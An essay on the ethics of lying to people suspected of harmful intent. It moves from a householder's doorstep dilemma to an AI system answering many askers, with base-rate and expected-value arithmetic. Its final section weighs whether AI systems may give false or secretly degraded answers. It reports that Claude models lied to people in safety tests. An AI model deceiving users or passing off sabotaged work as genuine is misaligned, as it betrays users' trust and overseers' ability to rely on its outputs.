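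Korsgaard also has a broader theory, on which the Formula of Humanity is an ideal that we may depart from in bad circumstances, including some that nature rather than wickedness brings about. Misleading evidence might be one of these. But the Formula of Universal Law still sets a limit that we may never cross, and lying to an open inquirer appears to cross it. (Alexander Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues against her reading of that formula, and if he is right, even the lie to the secretive murderer is in trouble.)

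So on Korsgaard's argument, Maya should refuse to answer the officer. Korsgaard notes that refusing "will almost inevitably give rise to suspicion of the truth", and suspicion is all he needs to search the house. Anyone who thinks Maya may lie to save Sam from him therefore needs a reason that concerns Sam's rights, as Constant's does, rather than the officer's manner of asking.

### Talking him round

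Still, Korsgaard says that if we think people are making an honest mistake, we may give them the facts and argue with them, and we owe it to them to assume that they have what they take to be good reasons. Kant held that nobody can forfeit this kind of respect.

The killer doesn't care whether Sam is innocent, so explaining it to him would be pointless, but the officer cares only about that. If Maya can show the officer that Sam was in her kitchen when the source supposedly saw him across town, the danger may be over, as it was for the servant in the wardrobe once the householder had calmed the captain down. A lie only sends the officer to look somewhere else, still armed and still mistaken about Sam.

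The debate about force suggests that the officer has a claim to the explanation if it would work as well as the lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a victim who could save himself from a mistaken homeowner either by stepping aside or by killing her. If he kills her, she seems to have a complaint of her own against him. The officer would have a similar but milder complaint if Maya deceived him when a ten-second honest explanation would have worked.

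But an explanation is rarely as safe as a lie. If she says "You've got the wrong man, he's been here all week," the officer learns where Sam is. Even "He'd never do that" reveals that she knows him. The officer then won't believe her when she says she has no idea where he went, so she can't try explaining first and lie only if that fails.

Suppose an explanation would convince the officer six times in ten, a lie would send him away nine times in ten, and he would search the house if either failed. Explaining instead of lying would then raise Sam's chance of being shot from 10% to 40%. The officer can't reasonably ask Sam to take that extra risk so that Maya can be straightforward with him. He could reasonably ask for an explanation if it were as likely to work as a lie.

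The figures change if the officer phones instead of coming to the door. Maya can then set out the evidence without revealing where Sam is, ask the officer to check it, and hang up if he won't listen, so she has much less excuse for lying to him.

If she has to lie at the door, she has more to do afterwards than if he had been the killer. He still believes that a murderer is at large, and he may shoot Sam next week. Once Sam is safe, she should take her evidence to the officer or his superiors and admit that she lied. Admitting the lie will make her a less convincing witness, so she has a practical reason to try explaining before she lies, whenever she safely can.

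## Whether lying to a suspect follows the rules for using force

Most of the theories so far come from arguments about killing and wounding, but Maya is only going to lie. It seems natural to apply the same rules to lying. The moral philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote a well-known book on lying, calls deceit and violence "the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings" (quoted in Lee's notes on her). If a man who is about to commit murder has lost his right not to be stabbed, he can hardly have kept his right not to be fooled. But a defender must use no more force than she needs, and it is less obvious how that limit applies to words.

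### Spies and undercover police

In a book on undercover policing, Nathan argues that people can, through their own actions, make themselves liable to deception and manipulation. If the leader of a violent gang befriends a new recruit who is really a police officer, then on Nathan's account the deception doesn't wrong the leader, just as a proportionate blow doesn't wrong an attacker. Nathan prefers this view to saying that the police wrong their targets in a good cause, or that undercover work simply does more good than harm.

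A gang leader's landlady who thinks he sells carpets has done nothing to forfeit her right not to be deceived. The police may still deceive her, but only if that is the lesser evil. They are therefore more limited in what they may do to her than to him, and they may owe her something afterwards.

Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, takes a similar position on spies. She thinks that guerrilla fighters who threaten other people's fundamental rights have forfeited their right not to be deceived, so a spy may befriend them to learn their plans if this is necessary, proportionate and effective. According to a review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, the book she is defending, her framework holds that a person can lack a right not to bear a burden because he is responsible enough for an unjustified threat, or because he has an enforceable duty to bear it to help someone in need.

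The duty to help others can require people to put up with far more lies than acts of violence. Few people think they have a duty to be stabbed to save a stranger's life, but most would accept a duty to lose an afternoon to save one. So in the parked-car version of Maya's story, where lying to the brother saves Sam, Fabre could say that the brother has no right against the lie. In the original version the lie helps nobody, so the brother has no duty to put up with it and keeps his right.

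Undercover police usually deceive people they only suspect, often to find out whether the suspicion is correct. Force has no equivalent use, since nobody may shoot a man to find out whether he is dangerous. Nathan doubts that the police must always use the least deception necessary, because they work under uncertainty. He also wants judges to have a central role in controlling undercover work, which should help, because a judge has less at stake in any one case than the police do. But a judge's approval can't make an innocent suspect liable. If people become liable through their own actions, a suspect who has done nothing is in the landlady's position, however strong the evidence against him looks.

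A reviewer of Nathan's book doubts that self-defence is the right model for police deception. Someone who designs a tax-evasion scheme seems liable to be deceived by the police, although the loss is spread so thinly that it may not seriously harm anyone. The police also have aims besides stopping a threat. Suppose an undercover officer finds a gang's bank accounts open on a laptop and could put the gang out of business by emptying them. Under the rules of defence, he should do that and leave. But he wants convictions, so he stays and goes on lying for months. The reviewer suggests that police deception is justified largely by what criminals deserve, which would also explain why an undercover officer may deceive a violent gang leader but not kill him.

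These objections matter less for Maya, who only wants the killer to go away. But if desert were the only basis for liability to deception, the officer hunting Sam by mistake would keep his right to the truth, because he deserves no punishment. Maya would then have to justify lying to him entirely by how it helps Sam.

### The commander's family

Fabre's most useful case for Maya's problem involves innocent people close to the danger. A spy moves into the household of a commander who is planning an attack, and has to deceive the commander's family as well. In her book, Fabre held that the spy may do this if deceiving the family is only a side effect of deceiving the commander, just as the deaths of people who live next door can be a foreseeable side effect of bombing an arms factory.

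Christie objected that the spy *intends* to deceive the family. He needs them to believe his story, because they might well tell the commander if they saw through it. Christie thinks the spy may still deceive them, because they could become a threat to him and because the lie is good for them. Without it, they might innocently raise the alarm, and the spy would then be justified in hurting them badly, perhaps even killing them.

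In her reply, Fabre accepts that her account was partly mistaken and that the spy may deceive the relatives on purpose. She denies that this is paternalism, because the relatives would have reason to consent to it. She also thinks the deception may protect them from the commander, who might punish them for having had suspicions, and that it spares them a terrible choice between exposing the spy and hiding him. She keeps the side-effect justification for people who will never endanger the spy, and still holds that deceiving innocent people on purpose is harder to justify.

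In Maya's story, a neighbour would be deceived as a side effect if he overheard her telling the killer that Sam had gone abroad and cancelled the dinner he was going to bring round. Sam's brother is different, because she aims the lie at him. In the parked-car version he is rather like the commander's family, since a true answer would make him call up to Sam and lead the killer there. The lie keeps him from getting his own brother killed, and he would surely agree to it. In the original version he is no danger to Sam, so Christie's argument doesn't apply to him.

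Christie's argument also assumes that we may sometimes harm people now because they *might* become a threat later. Fabre agrees, under certain conditions, but notes that some theorists of defence insist on waiting until a threat is imminent. That restriction seems right for killing but too strict for lying. Nobody would let the spy poison the family on his first night because they might find him out, but most people would let him lie to them on the same evidence.

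The same goes for the officer. Brownlee thinks we have a duty to stop an attacker for his own sake. Disabling the officer would go beyond that duty, but most lies stay well within it.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

All this suggests that Maya may lie on weaker evidence than she would need to use force. Alexander and Sherwin (2003) point out in *Deception in Morality and Law* that if lying is wrong only because it harms the hearer, the prohibition is rather weak and allows lies in self-defence and to avoid greater evils. The speaker can also take back a mistaken lie, which is a great advantage.

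But first someone has to notice the mistake. When the frightened resident attacks the innocent twin with a knife, the twin can shout "I'm his brother!" The brother at Maya's door is the only person who could correct her, but if her lie works, he thanks her and leaves, and she may never learn who he was. Someone who shoots an innocent man will usually hear about it from the police, but someone who lies to ten innocent callers may still believe they were all killers, and will then probably be readier to lie to the next caller.

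Lying is also easier than using force, which takes strength and nerve and usually has a visible result. Alexander and Sherwin quote the philosopher G. J. Warnock, who observed that no natural signs distinguish untrustworthy speakers from truthful ones, so if any speaker may be deceiving us, all of them may be. A householder who would never threaten a stranger with a knife may lie to several strangers a week without thinking about it. Each lie does less damage than a blow, but there will be many more lies.

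Bok's work is mainly about how badly liars judge their own cases. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains that someone planning a lie easily convinces himself that it serves a good cause, while the people he lies to seldom agree. Alexander and Sherwin report her view that liars overestimate the immediate benefits of a lie compared with the more remote damage to trust. In a passage that Lee also reproduces, Bok writes that the victims "have no way to judge which lies are the trivial ones", so they become wary of all deception.

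*Lying* (Bok, 1999) has separate chapters on lying in a crisis, to liars and to enemies. The same bias presumably affects how people apply these categories. If lying to a caller would be convenient for Maya, she has a motive to see him as an enemy.

According to Alexander and Sherwin, Bok accepts a lie only when the liar has exhausted the alternatives and could justify it publicly, so that reasonable people affected by it would accept it as legitimate. Fullinwider describes this as a procedure in which you look for truthful alternatives, weigh the arguments, and then try out your reasoning on other people, including people unlike you. If there is no time to ask them, you have to imagine what they would say.

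Fullinwider illustrates this with Bok's example of a recruiter who was proud of her method of inventing unflattering rumours about job candidates and watching how their referees reacted. He suggests that she might have seen the harm in it if she had imagined someone spreading a rumour about her.

Maya could try a similar test by telling the man that Sam has moved out and watching his reaction, but a killer and a brother would both ask for the new address. She would learn at least as much by asking him who he is, without deceiving anyone.

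The brother would probably accept a lie from someone who recognised his face from the photograph and couldn't safely stay silent. He would be less forgiving if she could have asked him one question first. Maya has no time to consult anyone when he knocks, but she has been hiding a hunted man for days and knows someone may come, so she can talk to Sam beforehand about who might turn up and what to say.

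### Lies about everything else

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal theorist, rejects the comparison with force more thoroughly. In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), a reply to critics of her book, she argues that our moral relationships depend on being able to rely on what others tell us about their own thoughts. In her view, a liar acts on a motive that is inconsistent with that reliance. The lie is therefore wrong for the same basic reason whether or not anyone believes it, so the fact that it does little harm doesn't excuse it.

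Shiffrin still thinks that Maya may give the killer a false answer about where Sam is. In a passage that Scanlon (2017) quotes, she says that the criminal's aim of using the information to commit a crime suspends the ordinary requirement of truthfulness between him and the speaker. Her later reply adds the condition that Maya *could not ethically give him* this information, since not owing it to him isn't enough. The suspension therefore covers only information that would help him commit the crime. Shiffrin argues in *Speech matters* that Maya may not lie to him about everything.

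Shiffrin's limit answers the worry that a killer who has lost his right to the truth about Sam might also have lost it about a worthless car, because it depends on the subject of the lie and rules out lying about the car. The rules for force limit how much harm a defender may do, so they might allow a small lie about the car if it somehow helped to save Sam.

Shiffrin also doubts that anyone can forfeit the right to the truth about matters that bear on his moral redemption, whether or not that truth would stop him from doing wrong. Suppose the killer hesitates on the step and asks what will happen to him if he gives himself up. Maya knows he would go to prison for earlier crimes, but she thinks he would put down his weapon if she told him the police had agreed to let him off. It seems Shiffrin would not allow this lie.

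Many people will think this is a mistake, since Sam's life is at stake either way. But Shiffrin gives a reason that is missing from the debate about force. She argues that we need to be able to trust what our adversaries say about their own thoughts, perhaps most of all during a conflict, because otherwise we can't resolve it without violence. If killers expect every offer to be a trick, nobody will be able to talk them into surrendering. She also denies that we may withhold truthfulness from people who break the rules, because a wrongdoer needs honest dealings with others if he is ever to rejoin the moral community.

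The brother's case is less clear. If the hearer's criminal aim is what suspends the requirement, the requirement still holds for the brother, and Maya's lie wrongs him. But Shiffrin also says that voluntarily providing this kind of information would be *complicity* in the crime. If Maya is sure that the man is the killer and tells him where Sam is, she does something terrible even if he turns out to be the brother, so this wording might let her lie to him. It also seems to cover the officer, who has no criminal aim but to whom she couldn't ethically give Sam away.

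Shiffrin also objects to police officers lying to suspects. *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?* (2019) questions whether her idea of a suspended context suits institutions, and whether insincerity necessarily makes the police worse at finding things out. It may not, but an innocent suspect has more to lose from being lied to than the brother does, because he needs to know what evidence the police really have against him to answer it.

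### A lie or an open refusal

A defender who could escape by closing a door may not use a knife, and the same principle should apply to lies. Maya can usually refuse to answer, play for time or ask a question, and Bolinger's requirement to seek better evidence when it is easy to get would oblige her to ask. So a lie has to protect Sam noticeably better than an open refusal would, not just better than the truth.

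Whether refusing to answer gives the hidden person away depends partly on Maya's habits. The killer learns nothing from "I don't tell strangers who is in my house" if she says it to every stranger, even when the house is empty, but it amounts to a yes if she says it only when she is hiding somebody. Someone who has always guarded her privacy will therefore less often be forced to choose between yes and no, as Kant stipulated.

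A lie can also steer the killer towards someone else. Fabre compares two wartime deceptions. In Operation Crossbow, the Allies fed the Germans false reports that their long-range rockets were hitting Central London. The Germans shortened the range, which spared Central London but killed people in South London. The British also let the German navy sink ships they could have protected, to hide that they had broken the Enigma code. Fabre thinks Crossbow needed more justification, because there the Allies contributed to the killing, while in the Enigma case they only allowed it.

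Christie disagrees. He thinks the Enigma plan is harder to justify because it gave the unprotected sailors a role. Fabre replies that the plan required only that the Germans believe nobody had discovered them, not that the sailors die.

Whoever is right about the sailors, the contrast helps in comparing Maya's options at the door. If she refuses to answer, the killer is no closer to anyone else. If she says "He's staying at number 40", she sends an armed man to her neighbours. "He left the country" is much better, though the killer might then threaten Sam's parents for an address.

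### How sure Maya has to be

We can use invented figures to see how these differences combine. Suppose the man is either the killer or the brother. If he is the killer, Sam's risk of dying is 30% if Maya refuses to answer, 10% if she lies and zero if she stabs him. If he is the brother, stabbing him kills him, while a lie usually just wastes his afternoon. We can count that as one-thousandth of a death, which is a rather high estimate. But if the lie sends him away with the medicine he would otherwise have left on the step, Sam's risk of dying rises by ten percentage points.

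Lying or stabbing does better on average than refusing only if the man is likely enough to be the killer. If the chance that he is the killer is *p*, the break-even point is where *p* times the gain if he is equals (1 − *p*) times the loss if he isn't.

| What Maya does instead of refusing | Gain if he is the killer | Cost if he is the brother | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabs him | 0.3 of a death | 1 death | 77% |
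| Lies, and he loses an afternoon | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Lies, and the medicine goes with him | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Lies, and the medicine goes with him, when refusing is nearly as safe | 0.02 | 0.1 | 83% |

The last row assumes that Maya refuses every stranger, so a refusal leaves Sam with a 12% risk instead of 30%. If refusing were just as safe as lying, the lie would be unnecessary even if Maya were certain that the stranger was the killer.

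These are minimum figures, calculated as if violating the brother's right were only one more harm to weigh and killing an innocent man were no worse than letting one die. Anyone who gives rights more weight will want a higher threshold in every row, with the largest increase for stabbing. The figures also rely on Maya's estimate of *p* without correcting it, and if Bok is right about liars, she will probably set it too high. A threshold of 0.5% is so low that a nervous person could persuade herself that almost any caller met it.

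So when it is uncertain whether someone is a wrongdoer, a lie is easier to justify than force, often much easier, but harder to justify than an open refusal to answer. Maya needs some evidence about this man, such as the photograph, beyond the fact that he asked about Sam. She should ask him who he is if she can do it safely. The lie should be only about Sam's whereabouts, and it should not send the man towards anyone else. If a truthful answer would harm Sam as much as it would in the officer's case, she can lie without settling whether the man is to blame.

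She should also choose the lie that does the least damage if she is wrong about him. If she says "He's gone abroad", the brother will take the medicine home and have no reason to come back. "He isn't here, but leave anything you've got for him and a phone number, and I'll see that he gets it" is just as false and may put off the killer nearly as well. If the man is the brother, Sam gets his medicine that evening, and Maya has a number to ring when she discovers her mistake.

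## From one suspect to a whole population of askers

Taking the man's phone number is a sensible precaution for Maya, who may only have to tell one such lie in her life. Suppose she would mistake an innocent caller for a killer one time in a hundred. If only one innocent man comes to her door while Sam is hiding there, she probably won't make that mistake.

Suppose a charity hides thousands of people in Sam's position and uses an AI system to answer its messages. A million people a year write to ask whether someone is staying in one of its houses. The charity can't consider them one at a time, so it has to decide in advance what the system will tell everyone who sends a certain kind of message. Some AI developers recommend thinking this way, by imagining all the people who might send a given message. If the charity's method also goes wrong with one innocent person in a hundred, the charity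 will deceive about ten thousand innocent people a year, and it can work this out before the first message arrives.

That doesn't settle whether the policy is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that every criminal justice system risks imprisoning innocent people, and that a large one is almost certain to do so eventually. Few people conclude that there should be no courts. But the charity can't offer Maya's excuse that she never expected to lie to an innocent man, because it expects to lie to innocent people about 27 times a day.

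### Most of the people a good filter flags may be innocent

Suppose 1,000,000 people write in, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious and would kill the person they are asking about. A filter flags suspicious messages. It catches 95% of the malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

There are 1,000 malicious people, so the filter flags 950 of them. There are 999,000 innocent people, so it also flags 9,990 of those. Fewer than 9% of the people it flags are malicious. The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is the share of all askers who really intend harm. If only 1 in 10,000 is malicious, the same filter does much worse:

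| | 1 in 1,000 malicious | 1 in 10,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Share of flagged people who are malicious | 8.7% | 0.94% |

The filter has a 1% chance of flagging an innocent person, but a flagged person has a 91% chance of being innocent in the first column and a 99% chance in the second. If the charity hears only that the filter is "wrong about 1% of innocent people", it may mistakenly conclude that it can be 99% sure each flagged person is guilty.

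Reducing false alarms matters more than catching more of the malicious people, since the filter misses only 50 of them in the first case. For even half of the flagged people to be malicious, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent people in the first case and fewer than 1 in 10,000 in the second.

Predictions about real violence run into similar trouble. COMPAS is a program that courts in several American states use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, cites an audit of its predictions. Of the people it had classed as highly likely to be rearrested for a violent crime, only 20% actually were. (Jorgensen is the same philosopher as Bolinger, publishing under a different surname.)

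### When lying does better than refusing

The thresholds for Maya's lie balance a gain against a loss, and the same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the share of flagged people who are malicious. Let *G* be the good the charity does by lying to a malicious person instead of refusing to answer, and *L* the harm it does by lying to an innocent person instead of refusing.

As with Maya, lying does better than refusing when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, so the break-even point is

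*p* = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

| Size of *G* | Break-even *p* | Does lying win at 8.7%? | Does lying win at 0.94%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of *L* | 91% | No | No |
| Equal to *L* | 50% | No | No |
| 10 times *L* | 9.1% | No, but only just | No |
| 100 times *L* | 0.99% | Yes | No, but only just |
| 1,000 times *L* | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

*G* is the value of a life multiplied by how much lying reduces the risk *compared with refusing*. For Maya, *G* could be large, unless she refused every stranger. The charity can easily make that its rule, and *G* may then be close to zero. So the charity may not belong in the bottom row, even though a life is worth far more than a thousand wasted afternoons.

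Lying also works less well as a policy than as a single act. A killer who writes to Maya's charity can write ten times under different identities, such as a cousin, a dentist or a florist. If he gets both yes and no answers, he learns that the charity lies about this person. If that is all he wanted to know, *G* would be negative.

The charity can't assume that *L* is just a wasted afternoon, either. Maya could reasonably ignore some unlikely ways her lie could do harm, but among 9,990 people a few will happen. Suppose that one flagged innocent person in a hundred is carrying medicine, as the brother was, and that sending the medicine away raises someone's risk of dying by ten percentage points. Then about ten people a year will die because of the policy. If lying instead of refusing makes each of the 950 malicious people two percentage points less likely to kill, it saves 19 people.

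So lying comes out ahead on the totals, if we leave out the wasted afternoons. But Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, notes that many philosophers think doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it. On the classic versions of this view, saving five innocent people isn't enough to justify killing one. If sending the medicine away counts as doing harm, saving 19 people comes nowhere near justifying ten deaths. Counting each of those ten deaths as five raises the formula's break-even point from about 5% to about 20%, well above the filter's 8.7%.

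### One man and a hundred men

Van der Vossen doesn't think a formula of this kind can settle who is liable to defensive force. Suppose Annie knows there is a 90% chance that Vince is liable to be killed, and that this is enough to justify killing him. Now suppose she faces a hundred people, and knows that ninety of them are about to kill five innocent people and the other ten are innocent. If she shoots one of the hundred at random, she again has a 90% chance of hitting someone who is liable, so the expected value is the same. Van der Vossen thinks shooting at random would clearly be unjustified, and concludes that the right choice can't just be the one with the highest expected value.

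The charity's situation looks more like the second case. It knows roughly how many innocent people are in the flagged group, but not who they are. If a 90% share of wrongdoers isn't enough to justify shooting a random member of a group, it would be surprising if an 8.7% share could make a random member liable to anything. Lying to someone is, however, much less serious than shooting them.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because it depends on where the 90% for Vince comes from. If it comes from the fact that ninety of every hundred men who behaved as he is behaving turned out to be killers, then Vince is one of a hundred men, ten of them innocent, and there is no obvious reason to treat the two cases differently. For the contrast to hold, Van der Vossen needs a different kind of evidence about Vince.

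In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger compares two prosecutions to illustrate a well-known puzzle from legal philosophy. In one, 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and the only evidence against Alex is that he was in the yard. In the other, a single prisoner attacked the guard, and an eyewitness who is right 85% of the time identifies Alex. Convicting Alex seems wrong in the first case and acceptable in the second, although he is more likely to be guilty in the first.

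Bolinger's explanation is partly about who bears the risk of mistakes. Relying on a statistic puts everyone in the group at risk, whereas a mistake can be less serious when the evidence traces back to the person's own voluntary behaviour. A flagged message falls between the two. The person chose to write it, while Alex was only standing in a yard, but the 8.7% figure comes entirely from what other people who send such messages go on to do.

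### Risks that add up

The charity will also lie to everyone it flags, whereas Annie was going to shoot only one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related problem from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot them if they are doing it deliberately, but not if they are unaware of the danger. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%. If the chance that each skier is innocent is 4%, the rule allows you to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is nearly 8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

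One reply is to apply the limit to each person separately, so that what matters is the risk to that person and not the risk that somebody gets hurt. This seems to help the charity's case, because each innocent person who writes in has only a 1% chance of receiving a lie. Michael Huemer, another philosopher, objects that under the person-by-person rule it is better to expose a huge number of people to a risk just below the limit, even if this guarantees serious harm to some of them, than to expose one person to a risk just above it. The same person can also face the risk repeatedly. If a worried brother writes a hundred times and the filter's mistakes are independent, he has a 63% chance of receiving at least one lie.

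It also matters when we measure the risk. Before anyone writes, an innocent person has a 1% chance of being lied to. Once the filter has flagged his message, the charity is about to lie to someone who is 91% likely to be innocent. The Encyclopedia reports a similar split among *contractualists*, who judge moral rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Some look at each person's prospects in advance, and others look at how people actually end up. In advance, the brother might well accept a 1% risk of a wasted trip in exchange for Sam's safety. If Sam then dies without his medicine, the rule is much harder to justify to either of them.

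### Acting on facts about a group

Some people use numbers more crudely, arguing that if a large enough share of a man's demographic group commits violent crime, someone who harms him in mistaken self-defence doesn't wrong him. Bolinger's 2019 paper argues that this doesn't follow from views like van der Vossen's, on which our rights depend on other people's evidence, though it might seem to. Several of her reasons apply to messages as well.

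One factor is the base rate. Men committed 79% of violent crimes in the United States in 2015. But even if a different man had committed each of those crimes, only about 0.6% of American men would have committed one that year. Similarly, most of the malicious people get flagged, but few of the flagged people are malicious.

Another problem is that everybody belongs to many groups. Bolinger imagines a group of 99 murderers and you. Ninety-nine per cent of its members are murderers, but that is no evidence that you are one. To use a group's statistics, we need some reason to think that membership is connected to the behaviour we want to predict. The brother belongs to the groups of people who wrote after midnight, who asked about Sam, and who made spelling mistakes, and each will contain a different share of killers.

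It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a fleet consists of nine very safe minivans and a motorcycle, so 90% of its vehicles are very safe. Once you know you're taking the motorcycle, the 90% figure gives you no further information about your risk. Similarly, if the filter has already accounted for the hour and the wording, the charity shouldn't grow more suspicious just because people who write at that hour are more often malicious.

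Bolinger's most important point is that concentrating mistakes on one group is a wrong in its own right. A filter could reach its 1% error rate by wrongly flagging innocent people at random. But suppose that 2% of the innocent people write in a second language, and that the filter wrongly flags half of them and nobody else. That is half of 19,980 people, so the filter still makes 9,990 mistakes, but every innocent person it deceives now belongs to one group. According to Bolinger, this wrong gets worse as the statistic becomes more predictive, because innocent members of the group then face a greater share of the risk. So the charity can't treat *L* as fixed while it looks for stronger statistical clues, because *L* may rise along with *p*.

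### Who still has the right?

The table shows what the main views imply about the two kinds of flagged people when only 8.7% of them are malicious.

| View | The 9,990 innocent people | The 950 malicious people |
|---|---|---|
| The facts decide | Keep their right to the truth | Have lost it |
| Frowe's mixed view | Keep it | Have lost it, but the charity still has no permission to lie |
| Ferzan's view | Keep it, unless they knowingly made themselves look dangerous | Have lost it |
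| The speaker's evidence decides | Keep it | Keep it |
| People answer for appearing dangerous | Keep it, unless the message was a fair and public signal | Have lost it |
| Constant's formula, as revised | Keep it | Never had it |

Van der Vossen's view gives the most surprising result. Unlike the brother at Maya's door, the innocent people in the flagged group keep their right, because the charity isn't justified in believing that any particular one of them is malicious. But it isn't justified in believing this about any particular killer either, so on van der Vossen's formula, lying to a killer wrongs him too. (He says the formula covers only core cases, so he could add others.) Suppose the charity buys a much better filter, and 99% of the people it flags are malicious. If that is enough for a justified belief about each of them, the few innocent people in the group lose their right without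 having done anything differently.

If the facts decide whether a lie wrongs someone, the charity wrongs thousands of innocent people, and it has no good excuse. Maya thought the brother was the killer, but the charity thinks each person it lies to is probably harmless. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that killing an innocent person is objectively worse the riskier the killing was, partly because a riskier killing shows more disrespect for the victim. If the same is true of deception, each of the charity's lies is worse than Maya's.

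The charity could still appeal to a *lesser-evil justification*. Like Maya's lie to the brother, each lie to an innocent person saves nobody. But the charity can't lie to the killers without also lying to the innocent people who write in, and the policy as a whole may save lives. The charity would then owe those innocent people what Maya would owe the brother, starting with a correction. It doesn't know who is innocent, however, and a correction sent to all 10,940 people would also reach the 950 killers.

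Kantian objections to lying are stronger when there are many askers. Korsgaard's defence of lying to the murderer assumes that he thinks Maya doesn't know what he is. But someone who sends a suspicious question can see that it is suspicious. If everyone lied in answer to such questions, he would expect a lie, so Korsgaard's argument doesn't cover him. Kant's claim that a lie discredits declarations in general is hard to believe of one lie on a doorstep but much easier to believe of ten thousand lies a year from one source, since even people who received a true "no" would have reason to doubt it.

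### Can sending a message be a fair signal?

Under Bolinger's rule, innocent people can lose the right only if their message is a public and avoidable signal of danger. An ordinary question about where Sam is doesn't meet that test, but the charity could try to create such a signal by publishing a rule, such as "If you ask what time a resident goes out, we may give you a false answer."

This would at least be fairer than lying without warning. But Bolinger relies on a community with shared conventions. In one of her examples, Alexis, who comes from an isolated place without guns, travels to Boston and points one at a man called Daniel. She loses her protection unless it is clear to Daniel that she doesn't understand what she is doing, because visitors are expected to learn local conventions. That is a reasonable expectation of visitors to Boston, but people who write to an AI system from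 all over the world haven't travelled anywhere, and most of them will never read its rules.

Asking a question also doesn't communicate that the asker means harm. Bolinger's 2019 paper describes someone who tells a friend that he doesn't need his car on Tuesday, when he needs it to get to a job interview. If the friend takes the car, the owner can't complain, because he said he didn't need it. Someone who wears a violent gang's patch similarly tells other people that he belongs to the gang. But someone who asks when Sam goes out communicates only that he wants to know.

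Publishing the rule would also show killers how to avoid the filter. According to Jorgensen's paper on criminal law, such evasion isn't a problem if people can avoid the warning sign only by becoming less of a threat. Someone who stops buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, for instance, will find it harder to build a bomb. Evasion is a problem when the sign is only loosely connected with the crime and people can easily change it without changing their plans. Wording is a sign of this second kind, because a killer can ask "Would Sam be free for lunch on Thursday?" and be as dangerous as before. So if the charity publishes its rule, killers will reword their questions, and the charity will mostly lie to people who never read the rule. If it keeps the rule secret, nobody can fairly be expected to avoid breaking it.

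Jorgensen argues that predictions in criminal justice must rely on things people can control, must be transparent enough for people to challenge, and must not impose unavoidable burdens on people that outweigh the benefits to them. She developed these conditions for police and courts, but the transparency condition also makes a refusal easier to defend than a lie, since people can't challenge a lie they haven't noticed.

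### Very small chances of very large harms

All this may seem to stop mattering when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a million people ask an AI system how to make a dangerous disease spread more easily. Only one of them is malicious, but a true answer would give him an extra 1% chance of killing a million people. Answering everyone would cause 10,000 deaths on average, so it would be reckless, even though the other 999,999 people are innocent.

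This is a good argument for refusing. If we again count a wasted afternoon as one-thousandth of a death, refusing does the innocent people harm equivalent to about 1,000 deaths, far less than 10,000. Even someone who thinks that lying is always wrong can accept this argument.

It isn't yet an argument for lying, because *G* measures the advantage of lying over refusing. If the malicious person ends up without the method either way, *G* is zero and the break-even point is 100%, however many people he wants to kill.

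A defender of lying can reply that refusing is unlikely to work exactly as well as lying. Someone who receives a refusal goes on looking, while someone who believes a false answer may waste months on it. If a million lives were at stake and lying reduced a malicious asker's chance of success by just one-tenth of a percentage point more than refusing did, it would save 1,000 lives on average. If one asker in a million is malicious, that is one-thousandth of a death prevented per asker, which is just enough to justify wasting an innocent person's afternoon.

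This is a fair reply, but the same arithmetic would count just as heavily against lying if the tiny difference favoured refusing. A false answer might contain something useful, or he might test it, find the mistake and learn from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when an outcome is very large, a small change in its probability makes a large change in expected value, so people who can't estimate the probability precisely may have no idea what they ought to do. Nobody can plausibly claim to know the difference in probability between lying and refusing to within a tenth of a percentage point. The case for refusing doesn't need such precision, because it depends on the much larger difference between having the method and not having it.

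High stakes also raise *L*. The innocent people who ask about a dangerous disease will include vaccine researchers, doctors and laboratory safety officers, and a false answer could do them far more harm than a wasted afternoon. A researcher who gets a refusal can ask a colleague, but one who gets a convincing false figure may use it in an experiment.

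## Whether an AI system should ever mislead a suspicious asker

A refusal would have been better for the researcher than the false figure. But designers of AI systems also have to think about the one asker in a million who wants to spread the disease. They can take three main positions.

On the *strict view*, the system should never mislead anyone, and should say so when it won't help. On the *exception view*, it may give false or degraded answers when the stakes are extreme and the evidence against the asker is strong. A *degraded answer* is one the system deliberately makes worse but presents as a real attempt, such as a program with a hidden fault. On the *notice view*, the system may give such answers only if users know in advance that it might.

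### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes close to the strict view. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is its published account of how it wants them to behave. According to the rule on lying, which Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* quotes, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The rule covers white lies, and also true statements that Claude picks to give a false impression, so it would forbid Maya's remark about seeing Sam at the station. Anthropic stops just short of making honesty an absolute requirement. (Semafor was reporting on safety tests in which a Claude model lied to people, so the rule is an aim and not a guarantee.)

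Anthropic wants Claude to be open when it declines a request, though Claude needn't give its reasons. It also must not present a watered-down result as its best work.

Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be the best policy for the whole group. Some help is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one asker in a million would misuse it. Other help is fine even if most askers mean harm, because they could do little damage with it. Anthropic also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

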